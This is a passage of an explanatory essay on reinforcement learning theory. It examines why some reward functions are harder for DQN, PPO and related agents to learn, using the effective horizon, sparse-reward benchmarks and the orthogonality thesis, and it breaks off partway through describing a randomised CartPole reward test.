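# Why some reward functions are harder to learn than others in deep reinforcement learning, and whether competence is goal-agnostic

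## What would it mean for competence to be goal-agnostic?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot body, and after each action it receives a number, the reward. Training shifts the agent towards behaviour that collects more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent learns using a neural network. The designer chooses the reward function, the rule that produces the numbers, and could reward the same simulated robot for running forwards or for lying still. Although the designer can choose freely, the same agent in the same environment masters some reward functions quickly and makes no progress on others. This counts against the idea that competence is goal-agnostic, meaning a general skill that serves any objective equally well.

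### One board, two rewards

In a simple example, an agent moves on a board of five by five cells. It starts in the bottom-left corner, and an episode (one attempt) lasts eight moves. The four actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The state is what the agent needs to know to choose well, which here is its cell and the number of moves left. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The random policy, which chooses every action with equal probability, is a reasonable model of a beginner.

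We can define two reward functions on this board. The near reward is 1 for every move that ends on the cell to the right of the start, and 0 for any other move. The far reward is 1 for every move that ends in the top-right corner, and 0 otherwise. To maximise the near reward, the agent steps right and then pushes against the bottom wall until the episode ends. The far corner is eight moves away, so earning the far reward takes four moves up and four moves right, in any order, with none wasted.

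The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, so the best possible return is 8 under the near reward and 1 under the far reward. Many algorithms also discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward on the eighth move counts for 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. The numbers below are undiscounted. The value function is the expected return from a state if the agent follows a given policy, and the Q-function is the expected return from taking a given action in a state and then following that policy. Both depend heavily on the policy. Under the far reward, a first step to the right has a Q-value of 1 if perfect play follows, and about 0.002 if random play follows.

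Deep Q-learning, or DQN, learns the Q-function. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it on seven Atari games. Their network takes in the last four screens and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with some probability it acts at random, so that it keeps trying things. It stores every step in a memory as a record of state, action, reward and next state, and the algorithm draws random batches from this memory. For each record, it moves the estimate for the action taken towards the target

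r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. The optimal Q-function satisfies this relation exactly, on average over possible next states (it is the Bellman equation), and DQN turns it into an update rule. Value therefore spreads backwards. Under the far reward, the last move before the corner gains value, then the move before that.

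Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, adjusts the policy directly. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, start from a network that outputs action probabilities. The agent plays a batch of steps, and a learned value function supplies a baseline. An action's advantage A is how much better things went after it than the baseline predicted. PPO makes actions with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It reuses each batch for several updates, which is risky, because the policy can drift far from the one that collected the data. So PPO maximises the average of

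min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Once a promising action has gone from a probability of 0.25 to 0.30, the formula gives no credit for pushing it further. PPO has become, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), one of the most popular algorithms among those that learn from their current policy's own data.

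### The orthogonality thesis

Philosophers call the idea that ability and goals can vary independently the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states that, with few exceptions, an agent of any intelligence could in principle have any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By intelligence, Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He allows for a few weak constraints. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible, and that giving an agent an arbitrary goal may still be hard in practice.

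In reinforcement learning, the reward function is an input to the algorithm, so designers can replace the near reward with the far one without changing any code in DQN or PPO. They can train an agent on any reward, which seems to illustrate Bostrom's thesis. But the claim that competence is independent of goals goes further than his thesis, because it also concerns what training achieves and how much training is needed.

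In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form says that for any tractable goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Even the strong form lets goals differ enormously in difficulty. For example, nobody could work out how to make a cryptographic hash of the state of the universe come out as zero, however well paid. Yudkowsky also says that the thesis is not meant to hold for every architecture or every way of constructing agents, so it may not hold for agents trained by deep reinforcement learning.

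In a comment on the LessWrong essay *emergent morality in ai weakens the orthogonality thesis*, a reader addresses this gap by calling reinforcement learning "a non-orthogonal architecture". The commenter writes that rewarding a Minecraft agent only for beating the game fails in practice, while an agent rewarded for exploring and gathering resources is much more likely to win. The comment reports no experiment, but it rightly makes its claim about a particular architecture. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that an absolute separation of intelligence from values is highly unrealistic, because what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs. Something similar is true of a reinforcement learning agent, whether or not the evolutionary argument holds. The reward shapes the policy and the policy determines which states the agent visits, so two agents with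 different rewards soon learn from different data, even in the same environment.

### Four claims in one

The inference from "any reward" to "competence is independent of goals" runs together four claims:

1. Every reward function has an optimal policy.
2. The agent's network can represent that policy.
3. Training finds it.
4. Training finds it at the same cost as for other reward functions.

Every reward function has an optimal policy if the environment has finitely many states and actions, and either episodes end or the agent discounts later rewards. If some action in some state has a higher Q-value under the current policy than the policy's own choice, switching to it produces a policy that is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere. There are only finitely many policies that pick one definite action per state, so the switching has to stop, and it can only stop at an optimal policy.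 This argument holds whatever the rewards are. However, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that a designer can't specify every task with a reward function of the standard kind. One exception is "always move in the same direction, whichever it is" on a grid where the state is just the agent's position.

It is less safe to assume that a network can represent a good policy for every goal. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment whose state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Each move drops the first digit and shifts the rest one place forward. The reward is roughly the leading digit, so a high return requires ones to keep arriving at the front. One action only shifts the digits. The other also flips (ignoring carries) the digit that lands in place H,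 where H is roughly the number of steps before discounting makes rewards negligible. The optimal policy is to flip that digit if it is a 0. This rule is easy to state, but as a function of the state it has 2^(H+1) separate pieces. Dong and colleagues proved that any piecewise linear policy earning at least 92% of the optimal return needs exponentially many pieces in H, which is more than any network of fixed depth and polynomial width can produce.

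Adding depth can in principle avoid this problem, because the number of pieces can multiply with each layer. The difficulty comes from the reward as well as the environment. If the digits shift in the same way but the reward is only a small penalty for flipping, the optimal policy is "never flip", which the smallest network can represent. *Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes* (2025) gives conditions under which the networks do not grow exponentially with the dimension of the state, though it also describes the theory of deep Q-learning as incomplete.

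A network may be able to represent a good policy that training never reaches. Schulman and colleagues trained one small network design on seven simulated robotics tasks and rescaled the scores so that the random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with its clipping parameter ε at 0.2. With the clipping removed and no other penalty in its place, the same network design averaged −0.39, because on one task training left the agent far worse than the random policy it had started from. DQN is vulnerable in a different way, because its targets contain its own estimates. Mnih and colleagues cite earlier work showing that combining Q-learning with non-linear networks could make the estimates diverge, and they offer the replay memory partly as a remedy.

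That leaves cost, and here the five-by-five board is enough. Replace the neural network with a plain table of 800 Q-values, one for each combination of cell, moves left and action. Start them all at 0, break ties at random and keep some exploration going. This table can represent an optimal policy for either reward, and Q-learning with enough exploration will eventually find one. The first three claims therefore hold for both rewards. Under the near reward, a random first move earns 1 in a quarter of episodes, so learning starts almost at once. Under the far reward, only 70 of the 65,536 possible sequences of eight moves end in the corner. Until one of those comes up, every reward is 0, every target is 0, the table stays blank and the agent goes on moving at random. On average the first reward takes about 936 episodes, or some 7,500 steps, and learning only begins there. On a ten-by-ten board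 with eighteen moves, the chance per episode falls to about one in 1.4 million. (The effective horizon, a measure of how far ahead a learner must search exhaustively before random play is enough to rank its options, puts this kind of difference on a general footing.)

The far corner is not a hard goal in itself. Earlier work had judged that problems of this sort need at least exponential time for a learner that starts with no information. Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that these problems become tractable if the reward includes a penalty for every action, or if the learner's initial values are changed. The penalty makes actions that the agent has already tried look worse than untried ones, so the agent explores new territory. The difficulty therefore depends on the combination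 of reward and learner, and a small change to either can remove most of it.

### A claim that an experiment could refute

To test whether competence is goal-agnostic, we can fix the environment, the learner (algorithm, network and settings) and the budget of training steps, and change only the reward function. Competence is goal-agnostic, for that learner in that environment, to the extent that the reward affects neither the number of steps the learner needs to reach a stated level of performance (its sample complexity) nor its performance when the budget runs out. Success across many Atari games is weaker evidence than it looks, because each new game changes the environment along with the reward. The test measures only competence. High return does not by itself show what goal an agent is pursuing because, as *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026)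 points out, training towards a single goal object leaves behaviour towards new pairs of objects unconstrained.

The level of performance cannot be a raw return. On the small board, the random policy collects about 1.28 per episode under the near reward. A perfect agent under the far reward collects 1. Read as they stand, these numbers would make aimless wandering the greater achievement. The units are arbitrary as well. Multiply a reward function by ten and every return grows tenfold; add 1 to the reward for every move and every return on this board rises by 8. Neither change affects which policy is best. A more sensible score places the agent between the random policy and the optimum:

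(agent's return − random policy's return) / (best possible return − random policy's return)

An agent that averages 2 under the near reward then scores about 0.11, and a perfect agent under the far reward scores 1.

The size of the rewards affects the size of the network's updates, so rescaling the score afterwards does not make the training itself fair. Mnih and colleagues faced this problem with Atari games, whose scores vary greatly in scale. During training they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1. This let them use a single learning rate for all the games, but the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

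The best possible return is often unknown, too. A computer can calculate it exactly for a small board, but for a simulated robot, researchers usually have to use the best result anyone has obtained, as in the PPO scores above. This means that if every run fails on a difficult reward, the best of the failed runs still gets a score of 1.

Learning speed and final performance should be reported separately because they can produce different rankings. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with ACER and another older algorithm on 49 Atari games. Measured by average reward over all of training, which favours fast learning, PPO did best on 30 games and ACER on 18. Measured by average reward over the last hundred episodes, ACER did best on 28 and PPO on 19. Similarly, an agent could make early progress faster on one reward function but end closer to the optimum on another.

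The claim is false if it covers every possible reward function. When the reward is 0 everywhere, every policy is optimal, so the agent has nothing to learn, and the score above is undefined because it divides zero by zero. A useful test therefore has to specify which rewards it compares. That set needs to be chosen carefully, because even a reward and its negation (the same reward multiplied by minus one) can differ in how hard they are to learn.

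## Why does a rare reward take so long to learn?

A beginner on the five-by-five board needs about 936 episodes to reach the far reward once, and it learns nothing from the episodes before that because they all return 0. Other environments can be much harder. With A actions and episodes of T steps, there are A^T possible sequences of actions, and in the worst case only one of them earns a reward, as with a combination lock. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) study deterministic environments, where an action in a given state always has the same result. They count the steps an algorithm needs for an even chance of returning an optimal policy. About T·A^T/2 steps are enough for any such environment, and no algorithm can improve on that figure in all of them by more than a single episode. For the board's four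 actions and eight moves, that is about 262,000 steps. The far reward is easier to find than in this worst case, because 70 sequences reach the corner instead of one.

### Guarantees that hold for every reward

An agent that keeps track of states can do much better than one that tries out whole sequences, because many sequences pass through the same states. An agent running R-MAX, an older algorithm, assumes that any action it has not yet tried in a given state earns the highest possible reward, and it plans its route accordingly. Each episode then either tries something new or is already optimal. With S states there are only S·A combinations of state and action, so in a deterministic environment the agent needs at most S·A·T steps. On the small board that is 800 steps for either reward. On the ten-by-ten board with eighteen moves it is 7,200, where random play takes some 25 million steps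 to reach the far corner once. (This does not contradict the worst case. In the worst environments every sequence leads to a state of its own, so S is itself about A^T.)

This bound contains no reward function. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) goes further and lets the agent explore before it is given a reward function. The agent can then be given any number of reward functions, and it has to compute a good policy for each from the data it already has. To explore, the algorithm takes each state and time step in turn, sets a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that time and 0 for everything else, and learns policies that get there. The agent then follows a random mixture of all these policies and uses the resulting data to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The algorithm can neglect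 states that no policy visits with any appreciable probability, because they hardly affect the return.

Exploring enough to prepare for any reward function takes on the order of S²A/ε² episodes, multiplied by a power of T, where ε is the permitted shortfall from the best possible return. The agent can then find a near-optimal policy for any reward function without further experience. Learning one reward function that the agent knows from the start takes on the order of SA/ε² episodes. Preparing for every reward function therefore takes about S times as many episodes, and Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this factor. If the agent only has to prepare for N reward functions, the factor shrinks to about log N, according to a result by Zhang and colleagues that *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites.

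So in a small tabular problem, competence can be goal-agnostic, at least as far as guarantees go. In large problems, the guarantees require too much experience to be practical. A video game can have ten million states even if every episode stops after 100 steps. With 18 actions, S·A·T is then 18 billion steps, and S²A is 1.8 × 10¹⁵ episodes before counting the other factors. Laidlaw and colleagues gave their deep learning agents five million steps on games of this kind.

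The equality also has a drawback, because it means every reward takes as long to learn as the hardest one. An agent that visits every state before it uses the reward spends as long on the near reward as on the far one, although it comes across the near reward within a handful of episodes. An agent that lets the reward guide its exploration can be much quicker on easy rewards, but then the learning times are no longer equal.

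For some objectives, there is no general limit on how many samples learning may take. These objectives are statements in temporal logic about an endless run, such as "the agent eventually reaches the goal", rather than ordinary reward functions. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, call an objective learnable if the number of samples needed to get close to the optimum, with high probability, depends only on the required accuracy and confidence and on the numbers of states and actions. In 2022 they had proved that infinite-horizon objectives in linear temporal logic are not learnable in this sense. The 2023 paper gives a sufficient condition for learnability: for any tolerance, there is a number of steps after which nothing that happens can change the score by more than that tolerance. Discounted rewards meet this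 condition because late rewards shrink towards zero. "The agent eventually reaches the goal" does not meet it, because a run that has missed the goal for a million steps may still reach it on the next one.

### Judging actions by random play

PPO and DQN explore much more crudely. They start by acting more or less at random, which in theory exposes them to the exponential worst case, yet they often succeed. Laidlaw and colleagues explain this by observing that in many benchmark environments, an agent can act optimally by always choosing the action with the highest Q-value under the random policy. This is the action with the highest expected return if the agent acts randomly from then on.

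They turn this observation into an algorithm called GORP, short for Greedy Over Random Policy, which builds up a plan one action at a time:

1. From the current position, try every possible sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence, play at random until the episode ends. Do this m times and average the returns.
3. Take the sequence with the best average, add its first action to the plan, and repeat from the next position.

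There are T positions, A^k sequences at each, m episodes per sequence and T steps per episode, so GORP uses T²A^k·m steps in total. Let m_k be the smallest m that gives it an even chance of finding an optimal policy. Since m_k can be written as A raised to the power log_A m_k, the two sources of cost combine into one exponent:

H_k = k + log_A m_k

The effective horizon H is the smallest H_k over all choices of k, and the total cost is T²A^H. Compared with the worst case of about T·A^T, the full horizon T has moved out of the exponent and H has taken its place. (The rollouts can also follow a pretrained policy instead of the random one, which gives a different H.)

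On the small board with the far reward and k = 1, a first step up or to the right has a Q-value of only about 0.002 if random play follows, and a step into a wall has a Q-value of 0. The random policy's Q-values rank the actions correctly, but the difference is so small that it rarely shows up in the averages. If GORP breaks ties at random, it needs a little over 100 rollouts per action for an even chance of getting all eight moves correct, so H₁ is about 4.4 and GORP needs about 28,000 steps. Under the near reward, the best action is better by more than 1 unit of return, and ten rollouts per action are more than enough. H₁ is therefore at most about 2.7, and GORP needs at most about 2,600 steps.

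Random play can also rank actions wrongly. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, give the example of a race in the mountains. The runner can take a ridge or a forest path, and each forks later. One branch of the ridge leads quickly to the finish and is worth 1, while the other ends in a chasm and is worth 0. Both forest branches reach the finish more slowly and are worth 3/4. A random runner averages 1/2 on the ridge and 3/4 in the forest, so random play ranks the forest higher, although a competent runner should take the ridge. With k = 2, GORP tries all four routes and finds the best one. A reward can therefore be hard to learn even if random play often earns it, because the best way of earning it may depend on later choices that random play often gets wrong.

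### Sparse, dense and delayed rewards

For problems in which all rewards are non-negative and a lookahead of k steps ranks the actions correctly, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, apart from a small correction,

H_k ≤ k + max log_A(Q·V*/Δ²)

Q is the estimated value of an action after the lookahead, V* is the best return still possible from that state, and Δ is the gap in value between the best action and the next best. The maximum is taken over all actions in the states that an optimal policy visits. The gap matters most because it is squared. Estimating a small difference takes many samples.

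In the sparse case, exactly one sequence of actions earns a reward of 1. After the correct first move, a random player completes the sequence with probability 1/A^(T−1), so Q and Δ both equal this probability, while V* is 1. The ratio is therefore A^(T−1), which makes H about T. Looking ahead doesn't help, and GORP does no better than trying every action sequence.

In the dense case, every correct action earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0. Q is at most 2, V* is T and Δ is at least 1, so the effective horizon H is about 1 + log_A(2T). With four actions and a hundred steps, H is about 4.8, compared with about 100 in the sparse case, even though the optimal policy can be the same in both.

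Delaying the rewards doesn't change the effective horizon. If the agent earns the same rewards as in the dense case but receives them in one sum at the end of the episode, a random player's total return after each action is the same as before. The sparse case is hard because a sequence with ninety-nine correct moves out of a hundred earns no more reward than one with none, not because the reward comes late.

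This conclusion depends on the setting, though. GORP can replay the same opening many times and compare actions. Delay can make learning much harder when an agent has to work out from total rewards which steps earned them. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step problem in which the agent already knows the transitions and the reward depends on d unknown parameters. If the agent sees a reward after each step, existing algorithms need on the order of d²/ε² episodes. If it sees only the total, every algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with d.

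Freeway, an Atari game in which the player crosses a road full of cars, lies between the extremes. Laidlaw and colleagues calculate that its first 50 steps, with three actions available at each, have an effective horizon of at most 10.2. The worst-case bound for a problem of this size is about 10²⁵ training steps, but PPO and DQN both solved it in under 1.5 million. An effective horizon of 10.2 gives a bound of about 180 million, which is still more than a hundred times too high but far closer than the worst-case bound, which is too high by a factor of about 10¹⁹.

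### How well the effective horizon predicts PPO and DQN

Calculating the random policy's Q-values exactly requires a complete table of the environment's states, transitions and rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues compiled such tables for 155 deterministic problems and called the collection BRIDGE. It contains 67 Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a suite of generated video games) and 33 small gridworlds from MiniGrid, with horizons from 10 to 200 steps. Acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values is optimal in 104 of the 155 problems. Within five million steps, PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51.

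The full bound is more informative than this yes-or-no property. Across the problems that PPO solved, the rank correlation between T²A^H and the number of steps PPO needed was 0.81, where 1 would mean that the bound puts the problems in exactly the right order. For DQN it was 0.74. These values are close to the correlation of 0.77 between the two algorithms' own step counts. The worst-case bound reached only 0.24 for PPO and 0.15 for DQN, and S·A·T reached 0.26 and 0.31. S·A·T was the closest of the bounds to the actual number of steps, typically wrong by a factor of 20 for PPO, compared with 31 for the effective horizon. But it isn't much use for telling easy problems from hard ones, because it assumes systematic exploration, which PPO and DQN don't do.

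These correlations do not isolate the effect of the reward, because each environment has its own reward, as in a comparison across Atari games. One experiment changed only the reward. The researchers made 77 versions of the MiniGrid problems using potential-based shaping, which adds rewards for progress without changing which policy is best. The changes in learning time predicted by the effective horizon had a correlation with the measured changes of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

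Laidlaw and colleagues conclude from this that the effective horizon accurately captures the effect of shaping, which seems generous. A rival measure, the effective planning window, counts only how many steps ahead the agent must look and leaves out any later rewards. It did worse for PPO, at 0.20, but much better for DQN, at 0.70. The effective horizon also predicted the size of the changes poorly, typically missing by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN. Bounds that don't include the reward, and so always predict no change, missed by factors of only 1.3 and 1.9. So with the environment fixed, the effective horizon gives some idea of which changes to the reward matter more, but it appears to exaggerate how much they matter.

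GORP also relies on returning to exactly the same state again and again, which is usually impossible when the environment involves chance. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, therefore replace its averages with a neural network that predicts a random player's return from any state, so that evidence from one state carries over to similar ones. To look further ahead, their algorithm, SQIRL, refits the network to the immediate reward plus the best predicted value of the next state, and does this k − 1 times. The stochastic effective horizon is the smallest value of

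k + log_A(1/Δ_k²)

where Δ_k is the narrowest gap between the best action and the next best in any state, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

To test this, they added "sticky actions" to the BRIDGE problems, which give the previous action a 25% chance of repeating at each step. In more than half of the problems, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values still earned at least 95% of the optimal return. Of the 155 problems, PPO solved 96, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL also solved 85% of the problems that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed. This is good evidence that PPO and DQN succeed for reasons similar to SQIRL's, but SQIRL had some help, since the researchers searched for the best k and m separately in each problem. The theory does not yet explain the problems that PPO or DQN solved and SQIRL did not.

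The effective horizon has other limits, which the original paper acknowledges. Calculating it requires the complete table, so it can't be calculated for full-length games and is awkward to use for matching two rewards in difficulty. The analysis covers only discrete actions. The deterministic version also leaves out generalisation, so H doesn't reflect the fact that an agent that has learned to jump over one pit may jump over the next one at the first attempt.

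### Which sparse rewards are tractable

The contrast between sparse and dense rewards also appears when the agent has no sequence of actions to get right. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which the agent picks a single number per episode, and its reward depends on how close the number is to a target. The agent learns by REINFORCE, a simple relative of PPO that makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The model is simple enough that the average course of learning can be calculated exactly.

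With a dense reward, which falls off steadily with distance from the target, the learning time grows with the logarithm of the initial distance. Starting twice as far away adds a fixed amount of time. With a sparse reward, which is close to zero except near the target, the time grows roughly as

e^(d²/2)/d²

where d is the initial distance divided by the effective width of the target. (This width depends on how generous the reward is and how widely the agent explores.) Doubling d from 3 to 6 makes learning roughly a hundred thousand times slower. Surprisingly, giving the agent more parameters to learn can help. If its choice also depends on features of the situation, the weights on those features at first move away from their correct values. This spreads the agent's choices more widely, so that more of them land near the target.

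Vastola and colleagues then add a penalty for effort, which pushes the agent towards choosing zero. When the reward is sparse, the target exerts too little pull from a distance, and the agent can settle into doing almost nothing, which they call quitting. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Christensen, 2026) found something similar in tasks where the agent has to remember what it has seen. A small, avoidable penalty on exploratory actions left the best policy unchanged but made agents converge on worse ones. Giving the agent a bonus for exploring solved the problem. Making the reward dense removed the need for a bonus only when the reward directly trained the memory that the task required. How often a reward is non-zero is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty, which depends on whether the rewards the agent does receive point it in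 a useful direction.

Some theoretical results rely on structure in the environment instead. Chen and colleagues prove that an agent can learn efficiently from a single reward at the end of each episode if the environment has a low coverability coefficient C. Any choice of one probability distribution over state-action pairs per time step has a worst-case ratio, which is the largest factor by which any policy's probability of visiting a pair can exceed the probability the distribution gives that pair. C is the smallest worst-case ratio that any choice of distributions can achieve. The agent then needs on the order of C·d·T³/ε² episodes, where d measures how complicated the candidate reward and value functions are. On the five-by-five board, C is at most 100, however rare the reward. But the algorithm has to search jointly through all candidate reward and value functions for the most optimistic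 combination that fits the data, which is impractical at scale and nothing like what PPO does.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *What Fundamental Structure in Reward Functions Enables Efficient Sparse-Reward Learning?*, write the reward function as a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. If the rows are roughly mixtures of a few basic patterns, apart from a small number of exceptions, an algorithm can fill in most of the table from relatively few observations. But their lower bound applies to a different kind of sparse reward, one that the agent rarely gets to observe even when it takes the right action. On the board, the agent observes its reward at every step, and the reward is nearly always 0. An algorithm working from those zeros would fill the rest of the table with zeros too, including the entry for the corner.

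### Progress on sparse-reward games

The best-known test of learning from rare rewards is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player searches a pyramid of rooms for keys and treasure. Reaching the first key from the start takes about 70 correct decisions. The usual remedy is an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. RND, a standard bonus, measures unfamiliarity by a network's prediction error. According to *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), most methods of this type still score zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The paper's own method, which monitors learning progress, made headway within 20 million steps, while RND took 50 million.

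Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, shorten the sequence instead. Their agent, Wayfarer, learns from its own experience which regions of a game are only weakly connected. Without using the game's reward, it trains ten "options", which are stretches of behaviour that carry it between such regions. A main network then learns when to use an option and when to use an ordinary action, so a handful of decisions can take the agent to the first key. In an ablation on ten difficult games, the median score (scaled so that random play scores 0 and a human scores 1) was about 2.5 times as high with options as without them.

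Other researchers let the learner restart from saved game states. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, run many copies of a game at once and save their states. The copies play almost at random. When one dies, a program called GowU restarts it from the surviving copy with the highest score or, if scores are tied, the one in the least familiar state. GowU doesn't train a policy at this stage. Afterwards, PPO learns from the best runs, starting near the end and moving the starting point back as it improves.

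The table compares these two systems with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and practises inside that model. The GowU scores are averages from Mhammedi and Cohan. The other figures come from Lintunen and Machado, who report the median run for each trained agent after 200 million frames.

| Game | Random policy | Human | Rainbow | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer | GowU, then PPO |
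|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0 | 4,753 | 0 | 2,524 | 5,108 | 196,312 |
| *Pitfall!* | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | −0.1 | −2.5 | 101,972 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,188 | 0 | 0 | 1,625 | 6,436 |
| *Private Eye* | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 39,990 | 40,468 | not tested |

The columns are not directly comparable, because GowU uses far more frames and can return to saved states, while Wayfarer has to play every episode from the beginning. Still, deep reinforcement learning no longer routinely fails when rewards are rare. Wayfarer now exceeds the human score in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where Rainbow's median run earned no reward.

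Wayfarer made no such progress in *Pitfall!*, where treasures are rare and penalties common. The random policy loses 229 points, while Rainbow, DreamerV3 and Wayfarer all end up at or just below 0. They have evidently learned to avoid penalties but not to collect treasure, which looks much like the quitting that Vastola and colleagues describe. The cause is probably not a lack of skill, since some of Wayfarer's options can cross deadly puddles and leap over holes. Lintunen and Machado know of no agent that has earned a positive return in *Pitfall!* while learning from a single running copy of the game, as Wayfarer does. Agents can do well without saved states, though. Mhammedi and Cohan list two that rely on exploration bonuses instead, MEME and BYOL-Hindsight, which scored 7,821 and about 16,200, both above the human score.

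A searcher that can return to a saved state avoids the exponential growth in the number of tries. On the five-by-five board, if it could always resume from the closest cell it had reached, it would need between two and four tries per move, on average, instead of 936 complete episodes. It would still need a way to recognise progress before any reward arrived. When Mhammedi and Cohan removed the measure of unfamiliarity from GowU, exploration in *Montezuma's Revenge* failed.

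They also tested GowU on simulated robots. A four-legged robot had to find its way through a large maze, and a robot hand had to open a door, hammer in a nail and move a ball. The only reward was for completing the task, except that the search for the hand tasks also used a reward for first touching the door handle, hammer or ball. On average, the search completed the hammer task after about 27,000 frames and the maze after about 10 million. The final policies worked from camera images and succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts. In all the games and robot tasks, training the final policy took far more experience than finding the reward.

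## Why is a reward without pattern hard for a neural network?

A reward can be hard to learn even if the agent receives it on every move. Suppose we draw a random number between −1 and 1 for each cell of the five-by-five board, keep the numbers fixed, and give the agent a cell's number as its reward whenever a move ends there. This reward is patternless because one cell's number doesn't help predict another's. Unlike the far reward, it doesn't require a search, but the agent has to learn each number separately.

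A Q-learner with a table has no particular trouble with a patternless reward. Whatever the reward, each update changes a single entry and leaves the rest alone, so the agent would learn just as fast if we shuffled the states' places in the table. With a neural network, an update for one state also shifts the estimates for similar states. The network therefore needs much less experience when similar states have similar values. When their values differ, learning about one state partly undoes what the network has learned about the others.

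### Three meanings of "random reward"

Researchers use the term "random reward" for rewards that differ greatly in difficulty. Sometimes it means a new random number after every move, regardless of where the agent is. If a coin toss decides whether each of the eight moves on the board earns 1 or 0, every policy has an expected return of 4. Every policy is then optimal, as it is when the reward is 0 everywhere, so an agent's lack of progress isn't a failure to learn.

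A patternless reward has a best policy, because each state's reward stays fixed. But the agent can learn a state's reward only by visiting it. This is manageable with 25 cells. In a game with ten million states, the agent would have to memorise ten million numbers, and it would visit most of those states rarely or never.

Other random rewards are random mixtures of sensible terms, and these are often easy. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, generated 128 of them for Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target. Each reward was a weighted sum of a penalty for distance from the target, a penalty for large movements and a term for reaching the target. The researchers drew the first two weights between 0 and 1 and the third between −1 and 1. Each draw therefore fixes only three numbers, however many positions the arm can take,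 and the reward mostly changes gradually as the arm moves. (Rewards built from a few shared components also have compact, low-rank representations.)

These rewards were random only within limits. Wulfe and colleagues ruled out negative weights on the two penalties because they would have made training difficult or ill-posed. For example, an agent that earned more for larger movements would have made larger and larger ones. Even so, when the distance penalty was small and the bonus for reaching the target was large, the reward was nearly sparse, and PPO needed more training than the experiment allowed. The paper also measures how well each trained policy did on the original Reacher reward rather than how quickly it learned its own, so it gives only indirect evidence that most of the 128 rewards were easy to learn.

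### Memorising random labels and random rewards

Neural networks can memorise patternless data. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports an experiment on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers replaced every label with a random one and trained standard image classifiers without changing any settings. The networks learned the random labels perfectly, and quickly once they started to make progress. Their error rate on new images was 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

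Networks started to improve sooner when trained on random pixels than on real pictures with random labels. This is probably because two similar photographs of cats may need different random labels, whereas two noise images are never alike. This suggests that randomness makes learning harder mainly when similar inputs need different outputs.

According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), these results rule out the explanation that networks generalise well from real data because they can only represent simple functions. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training on random labels first can help a network learn a later task, though it does harm under some conditions.

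Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the idea to rewards. One of their tasks was CartPole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it and earns 1 for every step until the pole falls. Their randomised reward test works as follows:

1. Divide the range of pole angles into three equal bins.
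2. Alter each bin with probability p, where p is 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.
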